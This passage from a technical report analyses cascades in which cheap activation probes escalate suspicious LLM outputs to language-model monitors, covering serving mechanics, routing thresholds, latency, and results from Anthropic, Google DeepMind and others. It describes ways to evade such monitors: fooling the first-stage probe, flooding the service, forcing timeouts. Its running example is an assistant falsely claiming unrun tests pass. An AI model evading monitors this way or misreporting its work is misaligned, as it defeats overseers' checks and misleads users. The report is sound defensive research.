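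Each of these schemes must mark positions that have no activation. *Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching* (factnn, 2026) traced a bug in vLLM to a table created without clearing its memory. vLLM never filled the rows for cached tokens, so the probabilities it reported for a prompt changed with the order of requests. A probe that read such rows would produce plausible scores from leftover data, possibly another user's.

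### When to discard a stored score

A stored score is the product w·x of the probe's weights and the activation. If a developer changes w, nobody can calculate the new score from the old one, because the activation is gone. Adding new scores to an old running sum would mix two probes' outputs into a meaningless number. The label on a stored score should therefore include the probe's version as well as the block's hash. Stored scores remain usable if the developer changes only the threshold or the linear mean probe's bias b, which the probe adds after averaging.

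Restarting a server may not remove the old scores. Some services keep the KV cache in a store outside the engine, and *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the store's contents remain available after scheduling and deployment changes. The store's key determines which entries count as equivalent. If operators put probe scores in such a store and leave the probe version out of the key, the service could load the old probe's scores for a new probe without an error.

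After a probe update, the operator can rerun the language model once on the text of active sessions so the new probe can score it, or let those sessions finish with the old probe and use the new one only for new sessions. If the operator has stored the activations, the new probe can score them without rerunning the model. Stored activations remain usable until the language model itself changes.

When a session nears the model's context limit, a coding agent often replaces its history with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found this at least once in 9.7% of the sessions they collected. Every block after the first altered one then gets a new hash, even if its text is unchanged. In one test in *EfficientAgent* (2026), rewriting early history lowered the cache hit rate from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%.

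When a summary replaces earlier text in the prompt, the old cached states no longer match, so the probe scores fresh activations. That is correct if the score should describe the current prompt. If a high score should count against the whole session, the operator has to record it outside the cache, because the summary may leave out the passage that caused it.

### Drafted tokens that the model rejects

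In speculative decoding, the served model checks all the draft module's proposed tokens in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and discards the rest, but it has already computed activations for all the proposed tokens.

Suppose the assistant has written "The function is fixed, and" and the draft module proposes "I ran all tests". The served model accepts "I" but then chooses "haven't". The probe's buffer contains:

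| Row | Input token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | and | already in the answer |
| 1 | I | accepted |
| 2 | ran | rejected, since the model chose "haven't" |
| 3 | all | dropped |
| 4 | tests | dropped |

Only rows 0 and 1 belong to the answer. Rows 2 to 4 contain activations for a false claim that the assistant never made. Including them would distort a running mean a little, but if the probe keeps the maximum, one high score from these rows would stay for the rest of the session and could cause a false alarm about an honest message.

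A large share of the rows can be unwanted. LMSYS reports that Qwen3.8 averaged 3.3 tokens per pass with its built-in draft module, including the one the model chooses itself. If a service with that average drafted four tokens at a time, each pass would produce five rows, and an average of 1.7 of them, about a third, would belong to rejected text.

The probe reads a middle layer, so it runs before the engine accepts or rejects the drafted tokens. The simplest solution is to calculate a score for every row but wait to update the running state until the engine has done so. If the engine accepts k drafted tokens, the software adds the first k + 1 scores to the state and discards the rest. Alternatively, the software can save a copy of the state after each row and restore the one saved after row k + 1.

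Models with a fixed-size running state have the same difficulty undoing rejected tokens. As *ReplaySSM* explains, ordinary attention can undo a rejected token by moving a pointer back in the KV cache, but a running state has already been updated with the token. vLLM saves a copy of the state for each drafted token, and PyTorch describes a similar method in SGLang. *ReplaySSM* instead keeps the recent inputs and updates the state from them later. In its tests, this made speculative decoding 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast as vLLM's standard decoding, whereas saving copies made it slower than decoding without speculation. The choice hardly matters for a probe, because five copies of a ten-head attention probe's state take only 400 bytes.

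### Moving or pausing a request

Large services often run prefill and decode on different machines. The prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the decode machine, which writes the answer. LMSYS's Qwen3.8 system also sends the model's running states, plus the draft module's cache and hidden states. If a probe scores the prompt and answer together, its state must be sent too. vLLM (2026) transfers each fixed-size model state as a single snapshot, and could send a probe's state the same way. In the programmer's session, which has 6.5 GB of keys and values, this would add 80 bytes for the attention probe or about 800 for the ten-token window.

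Some probes can avoid the transfer by scoring the two parts separately and combining the results at the end. For a linear mean, the software adds the two sums and the two token counts. For one head of an attention probe, with states (A_1, ℓ_1) for the prompt and (A_2, ℓ_2) for the answer, the combined state is

ℓ = log(e^(ℓ_1) + e^(ℓ_2))

A = e^(ℓ_1 − ℓ) A_1 + e^(ℓ_2 − ℓ) A_2.

A moving average depends on the order of the tokens, so the decode machine needs the average from the end of the prompt to score the start of the answer exactly. But with α = 0.5, the effect of that value falls below 0.1% after ten tokens.

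A session can also move between deployments (separate serving endpoints) from one call to the next. The research-agent sessions in Arya and colleagues' data used 4.5 deployments on average. The cache supplied 89% of the context when consecutive calls to the same model stayed on one deployment, and 29% when they moved to another in the same region. The new deployment therefore recomputes most of the earlier text, and a probe whose session score is carried over from the previous deployment would count those tokens twice. Some of these sessions may also switch between models, and a running score can't carry over from one model's probe to another's.

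Pausing a request can cause the same double counting. When GPU memory runs out, the engine may suspend a request and later rebuild its KV cache by processing the text again, as *EfficientAgent* describes. The answer tokens generated before the pause then also go through prefill. If the engine instead copies the KV cache to CPU memory and restores it, this produces no new activations, and the probe depends entirely on its saved state.

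Storing the position of the last scored token with the state handles all these cases, as long as the text up to that point hasn't changed. After a move or a pause, the software skips any row at or before that position. If the first new row comes more than one position later, some tokens have no score, and the engine should recompute them or mark the result as incomplete.

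## How a cascade decides which outputs to escalate

After the probe scores a case, the cascade either decides the case from that score or escalates it to the monitor. The escalation rule largely determines the cascade's serving cost and limits how many target cases the cascade can catch.

### The cost formula

On average, a case costs

c1 + r·c2,

where c1 is the cost of running the probe, c2 is the cost of running the monitor, and r is the escalation rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and measure r on harmless cases alone, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible share of live traffic. In the first section's invented example, the probe escalates 585 of 10,000 final messages, and 495 of those are honest.

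Suppose the monitor needs 25% as much computation as the assistant, which is roughly the overhead that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the probe needs 0.1%, the cascade adds

0.1% + 0.0585 × 25% = 1.56%

to the cost of the service, a sixteenth of what the monitor would add if it read everything. The monitor still accounts for nearly all of the 1.56%, so halving r would almost halve the cost.

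Lowering the escalation rate saves much less when the first stage is a language model than when it is a probe. In a cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built before they added probes, the first stage cost about a third as much per output as the second, which processed about 10% of the traffic. With c2 set to 1, the total cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Halving the escalation rate would have reduced the total by only 12%.

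The formula gives too low a figure if c2 is the monitor's average cost over all traffic and the escalated cases are longer than average. They may well be, because long texts cause more false alarms in probes that take a maximum. If escalated sessions have four times as many tokens as the average session, the figure rises from 1.56% to at least 5.95%.

The escalation rate r can also be much higher per session than per call. If each call to a coding assistant has an independent 1% chance of escalation, a session of 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one. An operator who plans for 1% of sessions would have far too little monitor capacity.

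### Why the first stage must not miss much

When the monitor has the final word on everything the probe escalates, the error rates of the whole system are

false positive rate = FPR1 × FPR2

share of target cases caught = (1 − FNR1) × (1 − FNR2),

where FPR2 and FNR2 are the monitor's error rates on escalated cases. In the example, the probe's 5% and the monitor's 3% combine to a false positive rate of 0.15%, while catch rates of 90% and 94% combine to 85%. Adding a stage therefore reduces false alarms but also reduces the number of target cases caught. Three stages that each catch 90% of what reaches them would together catch only 73%.

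In their earlier cascade, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first stage's threshold loose enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal testing. They set the second stage's threshold so that that stage, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

A weak first stage is more dangerous when attackers are involved than one would expect from its average error rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid the strong classifier by making the weak one confident that a prompt is harmless. They warn that even a small loss of first-stage quality on ordinary test data could give an attacker a significant advantage.

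### Three routing rules

Anthropic escalates every case that the probe scores above a single threshold. The probe's decision is final only for cases below the threshold, since the rest get a second check. This is a natural choice when target cases are rare and most flags are false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the two-threshold rule from the first section, sending a case to a language model only when its probe score falls between the thresholds. This avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but the probe must be accurate at both high and low scores. In the invented example, an upper threshold of 0.9 would remove 159 of the monitor's 585 cases, but the probe would flag 99 honest messages without the monitor checking them. A service with rare target cases needs a much higher upper threshold, or none.

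McKenzie and colleagues escalated a fixed share of cases. They ranked all cases by probe score and sent the monitor the k% closest to the median, so k = 10 covered the 45th to the 55th percentile. The other cases kept their probe scores. They measured uncertainty by distance from the median because their probes were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not mean even odds. In a separate summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues note that many false positives from the probe are acceptable under this rule as long as most fall in the uncertain region.

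That condition is reasonable for their test sets, in which half the cases are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, the median case is almost certainly harmless. With k = 10 in the example, the monitor would read the 1,000 messages in the middle of the ranking, but 90 of the 100 false reports rank in the top 585. It would therefore read more messages than under Anthropic's rule and find at most 10 false reports. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend routing around the median in a deployed system, where a high-stakes label would itself be a reason for further checks.

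| Rule | Cases settled by the probe alone | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | low scores | low scores are almost always harmless |
| Two thresholds | low and high scores | both ends are reliable |
| Share nearest the median | everything outside the middle k% | the probe's mistakes cluster around the median |

Escalating a fixed share does make the bill predictable, since r always equals k. An operator can keep that advantage by escalating the highest-scoring k% instead, using recent scores to set the cut-off. The drawback is that the monitor reads no more cases during a wave of attacks than at other times.

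The first stage can also look for a topic instead of an offence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns biology, and a more compute-intensive one to judge those that do. In the example of the unrun test, a probe could flag every message that reports test results, whether true or false. It wouldn't have to do the hard part, recognising dishonesty, but it would escalate many more honest messages.

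### Finding the best pair of thresholds

The simplest way to choose two thresholds is to put a band of equal width on each side of the probe's ordinary threshold. Kramár and colleagues tried this first but found it too restrictive, because mistakes on the two sides can have different costs. They then developed a method that considers every possible pair. (Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models suggested the core of it, which one of the researchers then checked and edited.)

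The method needs a validation set of N cases with known labels, a probe score for each, and the monitor's verdict on each. It starts from a policy that sends every case to the monitor, then calculates how much error each saved monitor call would add. If the probe passes the k lowest-scoring cases, the added error is

L(k) = sum over those k cases of (loss if passed − loss if the monitor decides).

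If the probe flags the k highest-scoring cases, it is

R(k) = sum over those k cases of (loss if flagged − loss if the monitor decides).

L and R can each be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the monitor is wrong. The total added error is L + R, since passing cases at one end doesn't affect what happens at the other.

This example applies the method to eight final messages, ordered from lowest to highest probe score. Missing a false report has a loss of 1, and wrongly flagging an honest message has a loss of 2.

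| Message | Truth | Monitor's verdict | Added loss if passed | Added loss if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | right | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | honest | wrong | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | honest | right | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | false report | right | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | honest | right | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | false report | right | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | honest | right | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | false report | right | 1 | 0 |

1. Add up the losses from each end. For k = 0 to 8, L is 0, 0, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1. Counting down from message 8, R is 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8.
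2. Plot each list against k and take its lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points. The slope of each straight edge is the added error per monitor call saved. The hull of L has an edge of slope −1 covering two messages, one of slope 0 covering one message, and one of slope ½ covering four. The hull of R starts with an edge of slope 0 covering one message, followed by one of slope 1.
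3. Merge the edges of both hulls into one list, lowest slope first, and follow it until the probe handles all N cases. This always takes the cheapest remaining saving, whichever end it comes from.

The merged list gives these policies:

| Probe passes | Probe flags | Monitor reads | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 8 | 2 |
| 1–2 | none | 6 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1–5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
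| 1–7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy sends only messages 4 to 7 to the monitor and makes no mistakes. The monitor alone would wrongly flag message 2, and the probe alone would miss messages 4 and 6.

Sorting the cases takes O(N log N) steps, and building the hulls and merging their edges takes O(N), so the whole method is O(N log N). For 50,000 cases, N log N is about 780,000, whereas there are 1.25 billion possible pairs of thresholds.

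Each straight edge between two policies represents choosing randomly between them. Suppose the budget allows an average of three monitor calls for these eight messages. Any fixed pair of thresholds that sends three messages to the monitor has a loss of at least 1. If the operator instead tosses a coin to choose between the four-call policy, with a loss of 0, and the two-call policy, with a loss of 1, the average is three calls and a loss of 0.5.

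An operator who only wants the lowest error never needs to choose between threshold pairs at random. The loss of a random mixture is a weighted average of the losses of its parts, so it can't be lower than the loss of its best part. At least one fixed pair of thresholds therefore achieves the minimum. Kramár and colleagues also welcome this for security reasons, because an attacker facing a random choice can resend a prompt until it gets the lenient policy. If that policy applies half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of meeting it at least once.

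The result is only as good as the validation set. In the example, the cascade beats the monitor because of a mistake on one message, and real validation sets may also have few cases near the thresholds. The mix of cases has to match live traffic, or the losses need weights to correct for the difference. Kramár and colleagues mention that a learned routing rule that uses more than the probe's score might do better, but their method works with any existing probe without retraining.

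### Combining the two scores

After escalation, the simplest choice is to replace the probe's score with the monitor's verdict, as Kramár and colleagues do. McKenzie and colleagues compared replacement with taking the higher of the two scores and with averaging them. Averaging worked most consistently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a weighted sum in Anthropic's production system:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

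These scores are logits, whereas McKenzie and colleagues average scores between 0 and 1. Logits have no upper limit, so one very confident stage can outweigh the other. With a classifier logit of −6, the combined score is −0.5 if the probe logit is 4, but 0.6 if the probe logit is 6. An operator who flags anything above zero would therefore flag the second output despite the classifier's low score. If the classifier's score replaced the probe's, neither output would be flagged.

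Averaging helps if the two stages make different mistakes. Treat each score as the right answer plus random error, with variance σ² for both stages and correlation ρ between their errors. The error in the average then has variance

σ² (1 + ρ) / 2.

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging halves the variance. If they are identical (ρ = 1), it achieves nothing.

Averaging can improve on the probe even when the second-stage monitor is weaker. If their errors are unrelated and have variances σ1² for the probe and σ2² for the monitor, the equal average has variance (σ1² + σ2²) / 4, which is lower than the probe's as long as σ2² is less than three times σ1². This may explain why McKenzie and colleagues got opposite results with two versions of Gemma-3-1B. The fine-tuned version was worse than the probe, but averaging the two beat both. When they averaged the probe with a version that was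 only prompted, the combination did much worse than the probe alone.

A probe and an external text classifier may make different mistakes, because the probe reads the assistant's activations while the classifier processes the text from scratch. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked a set of attempted attacks. The probe's ranking agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones. However, agreement between scores is an imperfect measure of shared mistakes, because two good classifiers should agree whenever both are right. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair on the test set, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for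 the probe and classifier.

A cascade raises fewer false alarms when the probe and the monitor make different mistakes, even if the monitor's verdict replaces the probe's score. Suppose a monitor reading all 9,900 honest messages would wrongly flag 99. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, only about 5 of those 99 are among the 495 honest messages that the probe escalates, and the probe clears the rest. If both stages make mistakes on the same messages, all 99 could be among the 495, and the cascade would raise as many false alarms as the monitor alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that this kind of screening is why their cascades sometimes did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone.

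### How long the user waits

Average serving cost is a poor guide to delay, because only escalated outputs wait for the monitor. If the monitor takes three seconds and the escalation rate r is 5.85%, the average wait rises by 0.18 seconds, but about one user in seventeen waits three seconds longer and the rest wait no longer than before. The full three seconds would appear in the service's 95th-percentile latency. Reducing r to 4% would remove the delay from the 95th percentile but not from the 99th.

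An escalated case has to wait for a place in the monitor's queue, for prefill of the whole transcript, and for the verdict. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-8B needs

1.6 × 10¹⁰ × S + 262,144 × S²

operations to read S tokens. They could ignore the squared term, which comes from attention, because their texts had at most 4,000 tokens. On hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the programmer's session of 20,000 tokens would take about one second. A transcript of 119,000 tokens, the median amount of cached text in the coding calls described earlier, would take 14 seconds. The text is six times as long, but reading it takes thirteen times as long.

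With prefix caching, the monitor's engine can keep its KV cache after an escalation, so the next check of the same session has to process only the new text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues relied on this kind of caching for an earlier classifier that read each answer in batches as the model wrote it. That classifier read all traffic, so its cache was always up to date. In a cascade, the first escalation of a long session will usually be slow because the monitor has not yet cached any of the session.

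A language-model monitor can reach a verdict quickly if it doesn't have to generate text. McKenzie and colleagues gave their monitors two ready-made replies, one for each label, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. A monitor that reasons in writing has to decode hundreds of tokens before it reaches a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight monitor of this kind and recommends it where accurate, explainable labels matter more than latency.

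### Holding, streaming or reviewing later

The operator can shorten the wait by showing the user some text before the monitor has finished. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two options for its Azure OpenAI service. By default, the service holds each chunk of the answer until the filters have approved it. With the asynchronous filter, text reaches the user immediately, and the service sends a warning within about 1,000 characters of any text that breaks the rules. Microsoft recommends the default for applications that can't remove text after displaying it.

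At 20 milliseconds per token, a thousand characters (roughly 250 tokens) take about five seconds to generate, which is long enough for someone to copy part of a dangerous recipe. A short delay matters much less when a coding assistant says "all tests pass" without having run them, because the programmer sees a correction a few seconds later, probably before merging the code. But a warning is too late if an agent has already deleted a directory. It may therefore be sensible for a coding assistant to stream its messages but hold any destructive command until the monitor approves it.

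A cascade can also stream normally and pause only when the probe's score crosses the threshold. The user will already have seen the words that raised the score, unless the service slightly delays the output. A 16-token lag would delay every user's output by about a third of a second at the same generation speed.

A paused session keeps its KV cache in GPU memory, which the formula doesn't account for. At 100 requests per second, an escalation rate of 5.85% and a three-second wait, about 18 sessions are paused at any moment. If each has 20,000 tokens, their caches take up about 115 GB across the service. The assistant could keep writing while the service withholds the text, but that computation is wasted if the monitor blocks the answer.

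| Design | Effect on the user | What can happen before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer | waits for the monitor if escalated | nothing |
| Stream while the monitor runs | no wait, but text may disappear or gain a correction | the user can read and copy the text |
| Review afterwards | no wait | the user can act on the whole answer |

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a cascade in which smaller, faster classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning monitor, checks. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs while the user is already receiving the answer, and OpenAI can still intervene if the monitor detects something unsafe.

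Reviewing escalated outputs after they have been sent is the least demanding design, since the monitor can run whenever GPUs are free. The review can lead to a correction, a suspended account or new training data for the probe, but it can't prevent harm from the answer itself.

### Bursts of escalations

A monitor with enough capacity for average traffic can still fall behind. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and processing times are random and there is one server, the average wait before processing starts is

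u / (1 − u) × average processing time,

where u is the share of time the server is busy. At u = 0.5 the wait equals one processing time, at 0.9 it is nine, and at 0.95 it is nineteen. Running monitors close to full capacity saves money but makes escalated users wait much longer.

Escalations also tend to come in clusters, which the model does not account for. A customer might start a large batch of unusual jobs, or a model update might shift the probe's scores. Suppose the service handles 100 requests per second and its monitors can process 10 escalations per second. At the normal rate of 5.85 escalations per second, the monitors keep up. If the escalation rate jumps to 20% of requests for five minutes, 3,000 cases build up and the last to arrive waits five minutes. The monitors then need another twelve minutes to clear the backlog, because they have spare capacity for only about four cases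 per second. New servers help only after they have started and loaded the monitor model.

During a burst of escalations, the operator can review the outputs with the highest probe scores first, limit how many places one customer may take in the queue, or review low-priority cases later. Answers that users are waiting for should have a separate queue from those reviewed after delivery. Raising the probe's threshold during a burst also shortens the queue, but an attacker could then weaken the screening by flooding the service with harmless messages that look suspicious.

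### When the monitor gives no verdict

If the monitor goes down, the cascade needs a rule for the cases it would have escalated. The options look very different in the example of 10,000 messages, if the outage lasts all day:

| Rule | False reports caught (of 100) | Honest messages flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cascade | 85 | 15 |
| Pass everything the probe escalates | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything the probe escalates | 90 | 495 |
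| Flag only probe scores above 0.9 | 60 | 99 |

If the language-model monitor is unavailable, passing every output keeps the service running but removes the protection. Flagging every output may be right for weapons-related requests, where a miss could be disastrous, but would be excessive for a coding assistant. For honesty checks, a good compromise might be to release the message, mark it as unchecked, and review it when the monitor is back. With two thresholds, the probe can still decide the clear cases, so only outputs scoring between the thresholds need a fallback.

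If the cascade uses a weighted sum and the software fills in zero for a missing classifier logit, a probe logit of 4 becomes a combined score of 2.2, and the cascade may stop flagging cases without anyone noticing. The operator should set a separate threshold for cases where only the probe logit is available.

If a live cascade passes a case whenever the monitor times out, a human attacker could also get outputs through by making the monitor time out. Kramár and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve, an automated program-search system, to look for jailbreaks. Their scoring at first counted a missing response as a success for the attacker, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited this by making prompts so long that they crashed the inference servers. They then changed the scoring to count a missing response as a failure.

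The monitor's response may also lack a usable verdict. McKenzie and colleagues found that language models often refused to classify the conversations in their tests, which is one reason they compared ready-made replies. When they asked models to reason in writing first, 77% of Llama-3.2-1B's responses and 35% of Gemma-3-1B's were invalid, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek V3 and 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The software therefore has to check each response for a verdict and treat a refusal or garbled reply as it would an outage.

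## What tested and deployed cascades cost and caught

The most detailed public figures for a cascade on live traffic come from Anthropic, in a 2026 ICLR paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. They compared four successive defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only the last defence uses a probe.

### Four defences at Anthropic

| System | Design | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
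|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | one classifier for prompts, another for answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | one model reads each answer together with its prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | a small model screens, a larger one judges | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | a linear probe screens, then the probe and a larger model judge together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

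The compute column shows each system's overhead relative to the first system's, which is set at 100. A serious vulnerability is a prompting technique that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. Red-teamers, who searched for these techniques, earned bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign.

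From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the production system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the classifiers scoring real conversations alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received, or 0.05% of all traffic.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, relative to the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers in 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in the middle of the table refused fewer harmless queries than the one with the probe. The rates come from different periods and different models, so small differences between them mean little. But these figures don't show that the probe reduced false alarms, so the argument for using it has to depend on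 its serving cost and robustness.

The 0.05% also depends on how rare weapons requests are. In the invented coding service from the first section, 1% of final messages falsely report a test run. A cascade that flagged only 0.05% of messages there would miss at least 95 of every 100 false reports, even if every flag were correct.

### Checking the savings

The cost formula from the previous section agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. If running the larger classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage cascade takes 0.43, as calculated in that section. In the production system, the probe takes almost no compute and the larger classifier reads 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055. The ratio of 0.43 to 0.055 is about eight, as is the ratio of 27.8 to 3.5. The comparison is fair because both cascades use a fine-tuned Claude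 Haiku 4.5 as the larger classifier.

The larger reported saving, a factor of 40, combines two improvements. A newer classifier with a better-optimised pipeline accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the probe, which lets that classifier read only 5.5% of traffic, accounts for a factor of 18. Dividing 27.8 by 0.43, or 3.5 by 0.055, gives about 64, so the newer classifier would cost about 64 on the table's scale if it read all traffic. The older exchange classifier, which did read all traffic, cost 150. (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put the first factor at 3, which doesn't quite fit their other figures.) An operator who adds a probe to an already efficient monitor can expect a saving closer to 18-fold than 40-fold.

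Anthropic estimates in its summary that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The original classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. The two need not match exactly because the table's baseline is Anthropic's later version of the original design. If escalating 5.5% of exchanges adds 1% to compute, running the classifier on every exchange would add about 18%.

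The percentage also depends on the model being served. The same cascade would add about 3% for a model that needs a third as much compute as Opus 4.0. Anthropic measured the escalation rate on Sonnet 4.5 but stated the overhead for Opus 4.0, which is from its larger and more expensive line of models, so the overhead on Sonnet was probably above 1%.

In an offline test on recorded attacks, a similar cascade was more robust than the larger classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic escalated 5.5% in production, giving up part of that saving, presumably to leave a margin for attacks not in the recordings.

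### What the red-teaming can show

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a technique that gets the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

One vulnerability is very little data for comparing rates. If the production system were exactly as weak as the last-generation one, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be 3.7, and red-teamers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. If it were as weak as the two-stage cascade, the expected number would be 1.7, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. The results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the production system is stronger than the last-generation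 one, and they can't show which of the two cascades is stronger. They do support the claim that replacing the small screening model with a probe did no obvious harm at an eighth of the cost.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two cascades, Anthropic gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward, and replaced four of the eight questions. Most of these changes make an attacker's work easier, so the later systems may have had a harder test than the raw rates show. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a bounty programme that finds none is weak evidence that none exist.

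### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues had far less live data but compared many more classifiers. They tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not test classifiers on the model's answers. The training set had 3,175 examples. For each type of probe, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

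The test data consisted of nine sets, four harmless and five containing attacks, all chosen to differ from the training and validation data. The sets ranged from 33,132 short harmless prompts to a few hundred long or multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted average. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security, which resemble attacks.

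| Classifier | Harmless security questions flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 14.09% | 8.74% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 6.71% | 10.64% | 20.85% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 7.04% | 3.33% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Ten-token-window probe, scored by single tokens | 12.75% | 3.58% | 22.01% | 2.50% |
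| Ten-token-window probe, selected for the cascade | 6.71% | 2.41% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 25.50% | 10.64% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 11.41% | 70.48% | 63.32% | 6.18% |

The security questions in this table are the short ones. The selected probe raised fewer false alarms on them than Flash did and missed fewer known jailbreaks, but Flash was better at catching attacks that developed over several turns. Because their weaknesses differed, the two were good candidates for a cascade. Sending Flash only the prompts on which the probe was uncertain gave a lower weighted error than either achieved alone. Once the error reached its minimum, sending more prompts to Flash raised it again. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every budget, even though the cost estimate treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

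### Where the Gemini figures disagree

The paper contains several inconsistencies that matter to anyone reusing its numbers. In discussing the main results, Kramár and colleagues write that the ten-token-window probe scored by single tokens outperforms all the language models, but their table lists it at 2.50%, behind both Flash and Pro. Elsewhere they say that their best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro and better than Flash-Lite, which the table supports.

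The stronger claim may be left over from an earlier draft. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. In those results, now in an appendix, the two leading probes have weighted errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Whether a probe beats a language model therefore depends on how much weight the operator gives missed attacks relative to false alarms.

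The published errors don't match the stated weights either. The error rates in the full table give Flash's published 2.04% only if each attack set has a weight of 2 instead of 5, and the same is true for the other classifiers. With a weight of 5 on each set, Flash would still have the lowest error, at 3.1%. The probe scored by single tokens would come second at 3.6%, and Pro and the selected probe would tie at 4.2%.

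The share of traffic that the cascade sends to Flash is also unclear. Kramár and colleagues give it as 8% in their opening figure and about 3% in an appendix, apparently for the same operating point. They also say that a cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash about 2% of traffic. These numbers might come from different data or different points on the cost curve. An operator would pay four times as much for the monitor at 8% as at 2%.

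The error bars are wide, and most of the cascades' operating points have overlapping confidence intervals. For the probes, the intervals show how much the result would change with another 100 random starting points. For the language models, they reflect the limited number of test cases, so a few cases can matter a great deal. Flash flagged about six of the 812 long harmless prompts and the selected probe about ten. Because ordinary traffic is weighted heavily, that difference of about four prompts accounts for more than a third of the gap between 2.04% and 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best cascade settings using the test data, which favours the cascades slightly.

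The evidence that better probe designs help is stronger. The selected probe beat the older designs in more than 99% of simulated repetitions of the training. So the study supports using a good probe in front of Flash, but it doesn't show precisely how much accuracy the cascade adds.

### A smaller saving on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested cascades on a broader target, which they call high-stakes conversations. In these, the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. They trained their probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. Their monitors were six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, some prompted and some fine-tuned.

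The 6,461 test cases, half of them high-stakes, came from six existing datasets, which include medical notes and dialogues, posts about mental health, conversations about harming others, and examples of assistants using tools. The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

The cascade sent the monitor only the cases in which the probe was least certain. McKenzie and colleagues found that, for monitors better than the probe, the cascade could match the monitor's performance with a third to a half of the computation. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when it handled 40% of the cases and the probe handled the rest as when it handled all of them, which cut computation by a factor of 2.5. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but some came close with much less computation.

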